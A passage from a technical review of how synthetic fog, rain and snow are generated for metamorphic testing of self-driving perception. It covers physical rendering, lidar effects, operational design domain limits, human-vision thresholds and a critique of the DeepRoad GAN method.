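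Xie and colleagues also trained programs to remove fog from pictures, then ran a detector on real foggy photographs cleaned by these programs. On one collection, the detector scored 69.7% when the programs had been trained with their fog and 59.7% when they had been trained with the standard equation on the same scenes. On another, it scored 55.3% both times. The extra physics may therefore matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the pictures. The physical simulation is also slow, and the whole set has only 500 scenes.

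### Rain in millimetres per hour

Rain is harder to model than fog because raindrops are between 0.1 and 10 mm across, fall at up to 10 metres per second, and in some cases are visible individually in images. In *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019) render rain from a rainfall rate in millimetres per hour, a photograph and a depth for each pixel, and they treat near and far drops differently.

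Most drops are too far away to fill a pixel. Even at 50 mm per hour, which is about where heavy rain begins, only 1.24% of them cover a pixel or more. The rest act together like thin fog, with a transmission of

$$t = e^{-0.312\,R^{0.67}\,d},$$

where *R* is the rainfall rate and *d* the distance. The paper gives no unit for *d*, but it must be kilometres, because in metres even moderate rain would hide a car 10 m ahead. At 50 mm per hour the formula implies a visibility of about 700 m, and a car at 80 m keeps 71% of its contrast. Heavy rain by itself is therefore a much thinner veil than the fog in the worked example.

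The program draws nearby drops one at a time:

1. A particle simulator computes where each drop of at least 1 mm is when the shutter opens and where it is when the shutter closes. It takes account of the car's speed, which tilts the streaks.
2. The program picks the closest match in size from a library of 20 streaks, each with 10 variants for the way a falling drop wobbles, and stretches it between the two positions.
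3. It works out the streak's brightness and colour. A drop acts as a tiny wide-angle lens that gathers light from a field of 165 degrees, far more than the camera sees, so the program has to guess the surroundings from the photograph. It then combines 94% of the light from the drop's field of view with 6% from the whole surroundings.
4. It blurs streaks that are out of focus, blends them into the picture according to the exposure time, and restores the average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

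The resulting streaks are sparse and visible only against dark backgrounds, as in real photographs of heavy rain. Lines of equal brightness across the whole image are unrealistic because they are neither sparse nor limited to dark backgrounds. Drawn streaks are still used, however. *RAW-Adapter* (2025), a benchmark for unprocessed camera data, computes its fog from estimated depth but takes its rain streaks from an image-editing toolbox.

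Halder and colleagues rendered rain of a known strength, so they could measure how performance falls as the weather gets worse. They used seven rainfall rates from 1 to 200 mm per hour, and seven fogs with visibilities from 750 m down to 30 m. At 200 mm per hour, each of six object detectors lost at least 12% of its clear-weather score, and three lost 25 to 30%. Fog reduced detection steadily as it thickened, but the effect of rain was erratic because a streak may or may not cross a distant pedestrian.

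Segmentation performance dropped far more. All six networks lost at least 30% in heavy fog and almost 60% in strong rain. ESPNet was among the best three in clear weather but came last in rain of 200 mm per hour, where it lost 85%.

These losses are large, but the largest occur in extreme weather. Halder and colleagues call 100 mm per hour "a typical autumn shower" in their introduction, though they later put the threshold for heavy rain at 50 mm per hour. Outside the tropics, rain of 200 mm per hour usually lasts only a few minutes. Halder and colleagues also note that the rain may look slight to a person while badly disturbing segmentation, and they suspect that the streaks are the cause. If so, the result depends on the streaks looking as they would in the camera under test.

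In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) examined the rainy images in nuScenes, a large collection of real driving data. The images are dark, with a heavily clouded sky and blurred drops on the lens, but no visible falling rain. The physical model draws falling rain and leaves out the drops on the lens, so on this point Zhang and colleagues' complaint about DeepTest applies to the physical model too.

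The physical rain model does not add gloom or wetness, so Tremblay and colleagues first passed clear pictures through a GAN trained on real rainy ones, then added the physically modelled rain on top. The GAN alone lowered one detector's score about as much as physically modelled rain of 100 mm per hour. With both together at that rate, the detector scored 7.5%, against 34.6% on the clear pictures. The effects the physical model omits may therefore matter as much as those it includes. But some of the drop must come from the GAN's own faults, since it blurs the whole picture and adds reflections of poles that are not there. People rated the GAN's pictures as more realistic than the physical model's, but the GAN offers no control over the amount of rain.

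The physical method is also slow, taking about two minutes on a single processor core to add rain at 100 mm per hour to one street picture.

### Lidar has to see the same weather

Many cars combine cameras with lidar, and fog affects the two differently. Daylight from an object crosses the fog once, but a laser pulse crosses it twice, so Panwar and colleagues multiply the echo from distance *R* by $e^{-2\beta R}$. In fog with 100 m visibility, a car at 20 m returns about 30% of its usual echo and a car at 80 m less than 1%. Droplets near the sensor also reflect some of the pulse. When that reflection is stronger than the weakened echo from the car, the simulated lidar reports a false point near the sensor and misses the car. Radar needs no such adjustment because fog barely affects its waves, which are about 4 mm long, while the droplets are at most 0.04 mm.

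In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, bad weather mainly changes the camera image and leaves the lidar data as it would be in clear air. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) and *Beam Prediction Based on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) both point this out and add the weather to the lidar data afterwards.

Adding fog only to the camera images can make a test misleading. The system may find the car at 80 m from a lidar echo that the fog has not weakened, and so pass a test that it would fail in real fog. It may also fail because its sensors contradict each other as they never would on a road, which doesn't show how it handles fog. Mohamed and Huang's program addresses both problems by using one visibility value to set the fog for both sensors.

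For rain and snow, *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines a physical model with a GAN and reports that the strength of the simulated echoes closely matches real data. Purely generative models have begun to change camera and LiDAR data together. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) changed only the sentence about the weather in the description of one motorway scene. Asking for rain cut the share of laser pulses that returned a usable echo by 26%, and asking for fog cut it by 18%, removing mainly echoes from beyond 50 m. The pattern is plausible, but a single scene is limited evidence, and a word such as "fog" does not specify visibility in metres.

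### What the physical models leave out

The most obvious omission is a wet road, which is darker than a dry one, reflects the sky and the lights of other cars, and can make lane markings very hard to see. Halder and colleagues do not model wet surfaces or splashes because, they explain, they would need to know the position and material of every surface in the scene. The spray behind a lorry is missing for the same reason. These effects may well affect a steering network more than falling drops do. The program also places rain streaks without regard to what is in the picture, so it draws some that should be hidden behind a parked car or below the road surface.

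The fog equation also leaves the original lighting in place. It only fades what the clear photograph contains, so sharp shadows from a sunny day stay on the road under the fog. Xie and colleagues could choose the sky for their virtual scenes and used 16 cloudy ones. Testers who work from photographs can similarly pick source images taken on overcast days.

People also behave differently in bad weather. Mohamed and Huang mention that fewer vehicles and pedestrians are out in fog, so real foggy images contain fewer objects. Drivers also slow down and turn on their lights. Fog added to a recorded drive keeps the traffic, gaps and speed of a clear day. This hardly affects a relation about the steering angle on a single image, but it matters a great deal for one about braking or following distance, because the recorded car may be going faster than any sensible driver would in that fog.

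## Limiting transformations to the conditions a system is designed for

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions in which the system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". The usual definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, gives the wording of SAE's 2018 edition. The conditions can include weather, place, time of day, traffic and type of road. For example, an ODD can limit how thick fog may get before a car has to stop driving itself, and how fast the car may go until then. The car must handle the conditions in its ODD whether or not its training data included them.

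ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), sets rules for writing down a system's operational design domain (ODD). It applies mainly to level 3, where a person must take over when prompted, and level 4, where no one has to. At level 5 the ODD is unlimited. The standard does not cover test procedures or how a car should monitor the conditions around it, so a tester has to work out what a written limit means for a synthetic image.

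BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020) gives units for specifying these conditions. It fed into the ISO standard and has since been replaced by BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), a guide to applying that standard. The 2020 taxonomy divides an ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements such as traffic. It measures rain in millimetres per hour, snowfall by how far people can see through it, and fog by the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength.

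### From a limit on visibility to a limit on fog

The 5% in BSI's definition is the same 5% that defines visibility in the standard fog equation, so the conversion takes one line. If the ODD requires a visibility of at least 150 m, then

$$\beta \le \frac{\ln 20}{150\ \text{m}} \approx 0.02 \text{ per metre},$$

where β is the fraction of light that each metre of fog removes. At this limit a car 80 m ahead keeps about 20% of its contrast. Any denser synthetic fog is outside the specification, and a change of steering in it does not violate the relation.

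This limit excludes much of the fog used in published work. All four of Kirillova and colleagues' outdoor levels are too dense, since even the mildest has a visibility below 100 m. Halder and colleagues' fogs range in visibility from 750 m down to 30 m, so an average over the whole series would mix valid tests with invalid ones. A flat grey overlay has no single β, so it can't meet or break the limit as a whole. The 50% overlay from the earlier example is denser than the ODD allows for everything closer than about 35 m and within the limit for everything beyond.

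A tester who sets β to exactly 0.02 may still produce fog denser than the 150 m visibility limit allows. If distances are overestimated by 15%, as in the earlier example, a requested visibility of 150 m becomes 130 m, and the tester would need to request 172 m to compensate. Haze in the source photograph also reduces visibility, because its β adds to the β of the simulated fog. If visibility was 1 km when the photograph was taken, adding fog at the 150 m limit again gives about 130 m.

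The table below does the same for other attributes. The rain and snow limits come from BSI's account of Capri, an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, and the lane width comes from another BSI example. The fog limit is the one given above.

| Attribute | Limit in the ODD | Bound on the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | visibility of at least 150 m | β at most 0.02 per metre |
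| Rain | at most 10 mm per hour | rendered rate at most 10 mm per hour |
| Snowfall | light or moderate, so visibility of at least 500 m | β of the falling snow at most 0.006 per metre |
| Lane width | at least 3.7 m | no narrowing below 3.7 m |

All six detectors that Halder and colleagues tested lost at least 12% of their score in rain of 200 mm per hour, twenty times the Capri limit. Those results are of little use for judging the Capri vehicle. Capri's ODD also excludes the heavy snow that DeepRoad's relation covers.

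Rain limits are safer stated as numbers than as words, because sources define "heavy rain" differently. BSI's "heavy" band runs from 7.6 to 50 mm per hour, where "violent" rain begins, while Halder and colleagues start heavy rain at 50 mm per hour. A tester who reads "heavy rain" in an ODD and looks up the rate in the wrong source could be wrong by a factor of more than six.

### Severity from 1 to 5

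Many benchmarks of corrupted images don't use such units. ImageNet-C, a widely used one, applies each effect at five preset strengths. Fog at level 3 is stronger than at level 2, but neither level can be compared with a visibility limit of 150 m, and level 3 fog has no particular relation to level 3 frost. The levels are fine for ranking networks under identical conditions.

Even the ranking of networks depends on which levels of a transformation the benchmark includes. Hu and colleagues tested seven networks on a similar benchmark of small pictures. The network that ranked first on the benchmark's compressed pictures ranked fifth when they measured its loss of accuracy over the whole range of compression that people tolerate.

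### Human eyesight as the limit

The other main way to limit a transformation is to use only settings that don't change human judgement. This doesn't require an operational design domain (ODD), and it also works for effects such as compression, which can't be measured in weather units. Hu and colleagues object that metamorphic testing tends to use every possible setting without finding out which ones leave human judgement unchanged.

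They first proposed the method in a 2020 workshop paper. Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, described three steps:

1. Find a kind of change that people tolerate, using research on human vision.
2. Write the change as a formal transformation with adjustable parameters.
3. Search for the range of parameters that people tolerate.

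The search used an image-quality formula instead of human judges. For one street photograph, random noise counted as invisible under this formula up to a variance of 0.067. The output of the detector YOLOv4 changed at a variance of only 0.001, where it mistook a sign for a traffic light. It also detected a car that it had missed in the original, and a relation that requires identical output counts this improvement as a violation too.

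The upper end of that range is hard to believe. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such formulas, a variance of 0.067 changes a typical pixel by about 66 levels out of 255, which anyone would notice. If the values ran from 0 to 255 instead, noise with a variance of 0.001 would vanish when the program rounded to whole numbers and could hardly have changed the detector's output.

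The 2022 study used real people to find the limits. On the scale of visual change described earlier, a visible loss of quality scores

$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF},$$

where VIF estimates how much of the original picture's visual information survives. For each of eight transformations, Hu and colleagues made 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures. Online workers saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise, and had to choose between "car" and "not car". Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The researchers then sorted the pairs by $\Delta_v$ and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals.

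They repeated the experiment for four transformations on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny, blurry pictures. The limits were quite different:

| Transformation | Accuracy holds up to (photographs) | Accuracy holds up to (tiny pictures) | Answers stay the same up to (photographs) | Answers stay the same up to (tiny pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
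| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Hu and colleagues also give 0.80 and 0.86 for brightness in photographs. They warn that the limits hold only for the task and the kind of picture that people saw. The value for frost therefore can't be assumed to hold for a windscreen camera. A driver also watches a road for much longer than a fifth of a second, and has to do more than decide whether it contains a car.

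None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this result overstates how badly they did. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, was right on 99.53% of the original photographs and 99.08% of the noisy ones. To pass, a network had to show that its accuracy had not dropped at all. Given the uncertainty in the measurement, ResNet50 would have needed to score about 100.5% on the noisy photographs. The standard for people was more lenient, because their limit was the point where a drop in accuracy became significant. Some of the networks' failures did reflect a real loss of accuracy. One network fell from 99.4% to 91.3% on tiny pictures with altered contrast.

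Human performance limits and the ODD can also differ. Most people can steer in fog with 100 m visibility, but a car whose ODD requires at least 150 m need not be able to. A car with radar might have an ODD that includes fog in which people see almost nothing. Where an ODD exists, it should set the limit, because it defines the conditions the manufacturer has undertaken to handle. The human limit is a sensible substitute if there is no ODD. It is also a useful check on what is expected of the camera, since a relation about lane markings makes little sense if nobody can see them.

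### Writing the ODD into the image generator

*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* puts the ODD inside the definition of a test. It defines the valid inputs as

$$I_{ODD} = \{x \in I \mid \forall c \in ODD : V(x,c) = \text{true}\},$$

where *I* is the set of all images, *c* is one constraint in the ODD and *V* is a function that checks an image against it. Both the source image and the follow-up image must belong to this set. The procedure chooses a transformation that fits the ODD, has the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL produce a candidate image, and checks the candidate. If the candidate fails, the program generates another.

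This is the right place for the condition, but applying it depends on *V*, which the developers never specify. They give no formula, trained classifier or human judge to decide whether visibility in a generated snow scene is above or below 500 m. The settings they report steer the model away from "low quality, distorted, cartoonish, unrealistic" content, which may make the snow look better but doesn't limit how much of it falls. As printed, the procedure also returns the replacement for a rejected image without checking it, unless the replacement function does so internally.

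The relation is defined to include only pairs whose images are both in $I_{ODD}$ and whose outputs satisfy the required rule *R*. This definition is also flawed, because a pair can be excluded either when the system fails or when an image is invalid, and the definition does not distinguish the two cases. Writing the relation as V ⇒ R does distinguish them.

One of the framework's relations narrows the lane and requires the car to steer as before. Under BSI's example ODD, any narrowing of a 3.7 m lane takes the image outside the domain, so a working *V* would have to measure the lane's width in metres and reject the image.

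The experiment doesn't fill the gap, because it tested whether violations of the relations predicted crashes when the framework was run on crash recordings from a simulator. The relation that adds snow flagged 141 of 196 crashes and raised 72 false alarms, a precision of 0.662. The developers report neither how many images the check rejected nor whether the rejections were correct. An earlier position paper, *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025), listed ODD compliance among the properties that the approach ensures, without an experiment.

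A fair test of *V* would use real photographs from days with measured visibility, some on each side of the limit, and count how often *V* sorts them correctly. A physical fog program needs less checking because the tester sets β directly. The remaining uncertainty is about depth and haze, and the tester can quantify both.

### Limits that depend on one another

A list of separate limits is often not enough, because an ODD can also restrict combinations of conditions. One of BSI's examples allows motorways in dry weather but not in rain. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), the draft of the later standard, gives an example where a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. If a tester adds light rain to a dry-weather recording made at 60 km/h, the follow-up input is invalid, even if the rain looks perfect, because the ODD allows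 the rain and the speed separately but not together.

Weather effects can also combine to produce conditions that the ODD excludes. Fog with a visibility of 160 m meets the 150 m minimum. Rain at 10 mm per hour leaves a visibility of about 2 km by itself, according to Halder and colleagues' formula. Together they reduce visibility to 148 m. BSI advises developers to consider combinations, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze, and notes that a table of allowed values may not capture such dependencies, whereas written rules can.

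The tester should therefore check that the system is designed for the combined conditions of the follow-up input, and choose source images accordingly. The rain test above needs recordings made at 40 km/h or less.

### What an image does not show

The speed in that example comes from the car's log, since a single frame doesn't show it. A frame also doesn't show wind, temperature or the quality of the radio link, all of which an ODD may limit. An image's brightness is a poor measure of the light level in lux, because a camera adjusts its exposure. The tester can copy these values from the source recording as long as the transformation doesn't change them. If it turns day into night or dry asphalt into ice, the recorded values no longer apply.

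A single frame also can't show whether rain is within an ODD's limits when those limits are averaged over time. BSI requires an ODD to state the time and area over which rainfall is measured, because the rate at the car can be far above the average. A limit of 10 mm per hour averaged over ten minutes permits short bursts of much heavier rain, so an image with streaks from such a burst may be valid. ISO's draft mentions a boundary of up to two minutes of heavy rain, which only a sequence of frames could test.

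BSI notes that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. A visibility limit of 150 m restricts how dense the fog in a camera image can be, but for a lidar the tester has to work out how the same droplets affect its laser.

### Systems without a published ODD

Testers can limit transformations this way only if they know the system's limits. The steering networks in much of the research come from a public programming challenge and have no operational design domain (ODD). An outside tester may not have access to a commercial car's ODD. ISO's draft lets the manufacturer set the boundary, and regulators seem unlikely to set a standard fog limit. In June 2026 the United Nations adopted rules for automated driving systems. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafts rely more on monitoring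 and a safety case (the manufacturer's argued evidence that the car is safe) than on fixed pass or fail tests. Manufacturers must also show that their virtual test tools are credible, according to UN News (2026).

The tester can still publish results that others can use by reporting violations separately for visibilities of, say, 500, 300, 150 and 75 m instead of as one total. A reader who knows the car's visibility limit can then ignore the results below it.

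A manufacturer that chooses its own ODD might set it narrowly to exclude failures, but the car may then drive itself on fewer days. ISO's draft also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the car will be used. If fog reduces visibility in a city to below 150 m on twenty mornings a year, a car whose ODD excludes such fog will still encounter it, and how the car responds is very important.

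### Outside the ODD

Fog beyond the limit is thus an invalid input for the steering relation but valid for a different one. ISO's draft calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. When the car is about to leave its ODD, it should prompt a person to take over, continue in a restricted mode, or reach a minimal risk condition, which BSI defines as a stable, stopped state. Outside the ODD, it should not switch on.

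Write $\tau_v$ for the transformation that adds fog with visibility *v*. For a limit of 150 m, the two requirements are

$$v \ge 150\ \text{m} \;\Rightarrow\; |D(\tau_v(i)) - D(i)| \le \varepsilon,$$

$$v < 150\ \text{m} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the system starts to hand over or stop}.$$

The second applies to the whole driving system, since a network that outputs only a steering angle cannot signal that it needs help. It also needs a sequence of images in which the fog thickens, because the car should detect the boundary before reaching it.

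A related rule works even when the tester doesn't know the system's limit. If the car requests a handover in fog with a visibility of 120 m, it should also request one in the same scene at 80 m. Failing to do so is an error wherever the limit lies. As in other fog tests, the tester must add the fog to the data from every sensor that the system uses to judge the weather.

The steering requirement also continues for a short time after the car leaves its ODD. A person needs time to take over, and a car that stops by itself has to stay in its lane while it slows down. If the handover takes ten seconds at 60 km/h, the car travels about 170 m in fog outside its ODD and must steer properly all the way. So if the network from the earlier example swings 11 degrees in fog with 100 m visibility, this may still be evidence of a defect in a car with a 150 m visibility limit, if it happens during those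 ten seconds. If the car were still driving itself ten minutes later, the defect would be its failure to hand over or stop.

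## Snow and rain synthesised by a GAN: DeepRoad

The fog equation works because uniform fog changes every pixel by one rule that depends only on distance. Lying snow follows no such rule, since it buries the verge, sticks to some trees and covers the lane markings except where tyres have cleared them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the road and the objects beside it need different changes, which simple image edits can't make. In DeepRoad, they trained a GAN on real pictures of bad weather to make these changes, and they describe the result as the first GAN-based approach to metamorphic testing. They released a first version in February 2018 and a longer one that September, which adds a module for rejecting unsuitable images.

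### Translating sunny roads into snowy ones

DeepRoad trains its generator with unpaired translation, which needs only a set of sunny photographs and an unmatched set of snowy ones. Training would be easiest with pairs of photographs showing the same street from the same spot with the same traffic, once in sunshine and once in snow, but such pairs hardly exist.

Two separate sets contain very little information about how individual pictures should correspond. A GAN on its own learns only to make pictures that fit in with the snowy set. Suppose left and right bends are equally common in both sets. A generator that turned every sunny left bend into a snowy right bend, and every sunny right bend into a snowy left bend, would match the snowy set perfectly and ruin a steering test. Zhu, Park and colleagues note in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*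 (2017) that infinitely many mappings give the same set of outputs. Their program, CycleGAN, therefore also requires cycle consistency, which means that translating a picture into the other set and back should return the original. This rules out many bad mappings, but the mirroring generator still passes, because mirroring a picture twice restores it. In practice these networks build each new pixel from nearby old ones, so they are unlikely to mirror a whole road. They can much more easily make a smaller change, such as moving the road's edge.

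DeepRoad uses a related method called UNIT, from Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017), in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*. UNIT rests on the assumption that a sunny and a snowy picture of one scene share a latent code, a set of numbers that describes the scene without its weather. Their example of what a code might represent is "car in front, trees in back". UNIT has six networks, three for each kind of weather. An encoder turns a picture into a code, a generator turns a code into a picture, and the third network is a GAN's discriminator. With *E*₁ as the sunny encoder and *G*₂ as the snowy generator, the program adds snow to an image *i* by computing

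$$\tau(i) = G_2(E_1(i)).$$

Training combines three kinds of loss, which are penalties that the procedure tries to make small:

- The reconstruction loss compares a sunny picture with $G_1(E_1(i))$, the result of encoding it and decoding it again as a sunny picture. The program adds random noise to the code in between and keeps the codes close to a standard bell-curve distribution.
- The adversarial loss is the usual contest of a GAN. The snowy generator has to fool the snowy discriminator, and the sunny generator the sunny one.
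- The cycle loss compares the picture with $G_1(E_2(G_2(E_1(i))))$, its translation into snow and back.

The same losses apply to snowy images, with the roles reversed. UNIT also forces the two encoders to share their last layer and the two generators to share their first. Liu, Breuel and Kautz acknowledge that shared layers alone do not guarantee the same code for matching scenes, so they also rely on adversarial training to achieve this.

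They could measure accuracy only where matching pairs of images exist, so they translated satellite photographs into street maps and compared each pixel with the real map. The full method got 60.0% of pixels right to within 16 colour levels. Dropping either the shared layers or the cycle loss lowered this to about 57%, so each constraint helps a little. For snowy streets, which have no matching pairs, they show only examples.

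Liu, Breuel and Kautz also say that UNIT learns only one kind of output for each input. A tester therefore cannot set it to produce lighter snow or a given visibility.

### Two videos and three steering networks

Zhang and colleagues took their sunny pictures from two episodes of highway driving in the Udacity data, of 15,212 and 5,614 frames. For bad weather, they used 1,000 frames from a YouTube video of heavy snow and 1,000 from one of hard rain. They skipped neighbouring frames that looked alike and reduced every picture to 320 by 240 pixels. They chose videos longer than 20 minutes to get more variety, but one video per condition still gives very little variety. By comparison, Liu, Breuel and Kautz had trained UNIT on 6,044 snowy and 28,915 rainy street pictures from different days and cities.

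Zhang and colleagues list the videos' titles in the first version. The snow video shows a drive in Greenville, North Carolina, at 7:00 on a January morning, around sunrise. They find it interesting that in one snowy picture the sky is rather dark and the GAN has drawn light in front of the car. The early hour may well explain this. If so, the transformation changes the time of day as well as the weather, and a network that fails may be failing because of the dark.

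The rain video is called "Rain on a car roof 1 hour asmr". Zhang and colleagues manually removed frames that showed wipers crossing the windscreen, since wipers could spoil the synthetic images. This is sensible for training a GAN, but a camera behind a windscreen in hard rain constantly records wipers, so the synthetic rain images lack something that a real system has to cope with.

DeepRoad tests three networks from the Udacity challenge. Autumn first computes optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the picture from one frame to the next, and a convolutional network turns this into a steering angle. Chauffeur extracts features from each frame and passes them to a recurrent network, which carries information forward in time and predicts the angle from the previous 100 frames. Rwightman's internal design is not public, but DeepRoad can still test it because the test only compares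 outputs.

The number of inconsistencies is

$$IB(D, \mathbb{I}) = \sum_{i \in \mathbb{I}} \mathbf{1}\big(|D(i) - D(\tau(i))| > \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each frame whose steering angle moves by more than ε adds one.

| Weather | Network | More than 10° | More than 20° | More than 30° | More than 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
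| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

### Reading the counts

Zhang and colleagues report thousands of inconsistent behaviours, but they count each video frame separately. The Udacity camera recorded 20 frames per second, according to *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), so Autumn's 5,279 rain inconsistencies amount to less than four and a half minutes of driving. Because neighbouring frames show almost the same road, one badly translated stretch could produce hundreds of inconsistencies.

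Zhang and colleagues also do not state how many frames they tested to get each count. If they used both episodes throughout, Autumn was inconsistent on 56% of frames in snow and 25% in rain. If they tested rain on only the shorter episode, the 5,279 inconsistent frames in rain would be 94% of it. The table therefore does not reliably show whether rain or snow is worse for a given network.

Rwightman's rain count falls from 656 to 0 as the tolerance rises from 10 to 40 degrees, but neither end of that range is very informative. Ul Haq and colleagues count any angle above 3 degrees in the shorter episode as a real curve in the road, so even a 10-degree tolerance is generous on a highway. A tolerance of 40 degrees exceeds the 25 degrees usually taken as the maximum steering angle in this data.

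The ranking of the networks varies less than the counts. Autumn has the most inconsistencies and Rwightman the fewest at every tolerance in both kinds of weather, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepRoad can measure robustness. But a network that always steered straight ahead would have no inconsistencies. Rwightman, the most consistent of the three networks, was also the least accurate on ordinary roads, finishing below Autumn and Chauffeur in the Udacity challenge, which judged accuracy.

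### Why Autumn's rain count never changes

Autumn's count was 5,279 at every tolerance, so whenever rain changed its steering by more than 10 degrees, the change was more than 40 degrees. If rain only made steering harder for the network, Autumn should have made some moderate errors too, as Chauffeur did.

The size of the jumps is odd as well. Ul Haq and colleagues follow Tian and colleagues in reading the data's scale of −1 to 1 as 25 degrees to either side, though they found no explicit statement of the unit. On that reading, two angles within the scale can differ by more than 40 degrees only if one is a sharp left and the other a sharp right. But on the 5,614 real frames of the shorter episode, Autumn's output was within 0.85 degrees of the human driver's on average. A jump of 40 degrees from a nearly straight course would go off the scale. Either Autumn's output went off the scale, or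 Zhang and colleagues converted the numbers to degrees differently. Either way, the pattern looks more like a breakdown than a gradual loss of accuracy in bad weather.

Autumn uses optical flow, which is computed from successive frames, so Zhang and colleagues are not quite right to suggest that it does badly because it is purely convolutional and makes no use of earlier frames. Its use of optical flow may be another cause. UNIT translates each frame separately, so it may draw a patch of snow or a reflection slightly differently each time, which makes the video flicker. *Learning Temporally and Semantically Consistent Unpaired Video-to-video Translation*, a 2022 paper on this problem, explains that flicker occurs even if every frame is translated correctly. Optical flow computed from such a video would contain motion that never happened on the road.

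Park, Woo and colleagues (2019), in *Preserving Semantic and Temporal Consistency for Unpaired Video-to-Video Translation*, measured flicker in driving video from a computer game by shifting each frame along the known motion of the scene and comparing it with its neighbour. The remaining colour difference was 0.000264 in the original video and 0.002017, nearly eight times as much, after CycleGAN translated it frame by frame.

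It is an inference that flicker caused Autumn's failures. Neither version of DeepRoad tested this, and Park and colleagues measured CycleGAN rather than UNIT. Ul Haq and colleagues provide some indirect support. They matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of the real Udacity video, and Autumn's average error on the simulated drive was within 2.5 degrees of its error on the real one in 95.6% of pairs, compared with 66.3% for Chauffeur. Autumn therefore coped better than Chauffeur with artificial images when the motion in them was smooth, but far worse in DeepRoad, where the motion was probably not smooth. However, the simulated drives were all sunny, so Autumn may just be bad in rain and snow. Real snowflakes and wipers also disturb optical flow, so a network built on optical flow might fail in a real snowstorm for much the same reason.

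A simple control would help separate these explanations. UNIT can also encode a sunny frame and decode it as a sunny frame, which applies the same encoding and decoding process without changing the weather. If Autumn's steering jumped on that video too, the weather could not be the cause. Stable steering would be weaker evidence that the weather was the cause, because reconstruction is easier than translation and probably produces less flicker.

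Errors this large would be dangerous if they also occurred in real weather. When Ul Haq and colleagues let the networks steer a simulated car, every large error they had found on recorded images corresponded to a severe safety violation.

### Cars that vanish and roads that may move

To let readers judge realism, Zhang and colleagues print some synthetic pictures and some stills from the YouTube videos. They write that the synthetic pictures "can hardly be distinguished from genuine ones", but they did not test whether people can tell them apart. In the longer version, they acknowledge that they lacked a good standard and that their approach is "less objective". They considered the Inception Score, an automatic rating of generated pictures, but rejected it because other researchers had shown that it gives little useful guidance for comparing generators.

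They also warn that trees or cars may be missing from the synthetic pictures because nobody can control what the GAN generates. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, show how this happens. They trained CycleGAN to turn one type of brain scan into another, varying the share of target scans with tumours from 0% to 100%. When no target scans had tumours, CycleGAN removed them from patients' scans, and when all of them did, it added tumours to healthy brains. The discriminator compares whole sets of pictures, so a feature that is rarer in the target set helps it identify fakes, and the generator does better by leaving that feature out.

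Cohen and colleagues include UNIT among the methods that match sets in this way. If the drive through Greenville had fewer cars than the Udacity drives, training would have rewarded DeepRoad's generator for erasing cars. Differences in lane markings or road shape would have a similar effect. For example, a video with more bends than the Udacity highways would reward the generator for bending the road.

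The cycle loss does not reliably prevent this. Park and colleagues point out that it can be zero no matter how wrong the forward translation is, as long as the return translation recovers the original. In their experiments, some translation programs turned sky into buildings. *CycleGAN with three different unpaired datasets* (2022) shows an example closer to a road test, in which a woman standing in front of a tree in a summer photograph disappears in the winter version.

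For DeepRoad's relation, a missing tree is harmless and a missing car usually is too, because the correct steering angle on a highway rarely depends on either. For a relation about braking, the missing woman would change the correct output completely. The steering relation depends on the edges of the road and the lane markings staying in place. Zhang and colleagues say, based on looking at examples, that the pictures keep the major features of the originals, such as the shape of the road. Neither version measures this. Their complaint about DeepTest, that nobody can tell whether the network or the testing technique is at fault, therefore also applies to DeepRoad. The problem may be even harder to resolve there, because a slight shift of the road in a convincing picture is less obvious than a badly drawn raindrop.

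### The module that rejects bad weather

The longer version's second module is meant to run in the car and reject images for which the steering network is unprepared. Zhang and colleagues take the in-distribution view of validity. Since they cannot compute how likely an image is, they use its distance from the training images instead:

1. VGGNet, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, processes the image. The module takes the features from one layer as a description of content, and the correlations between features in another layer as a description of texture.
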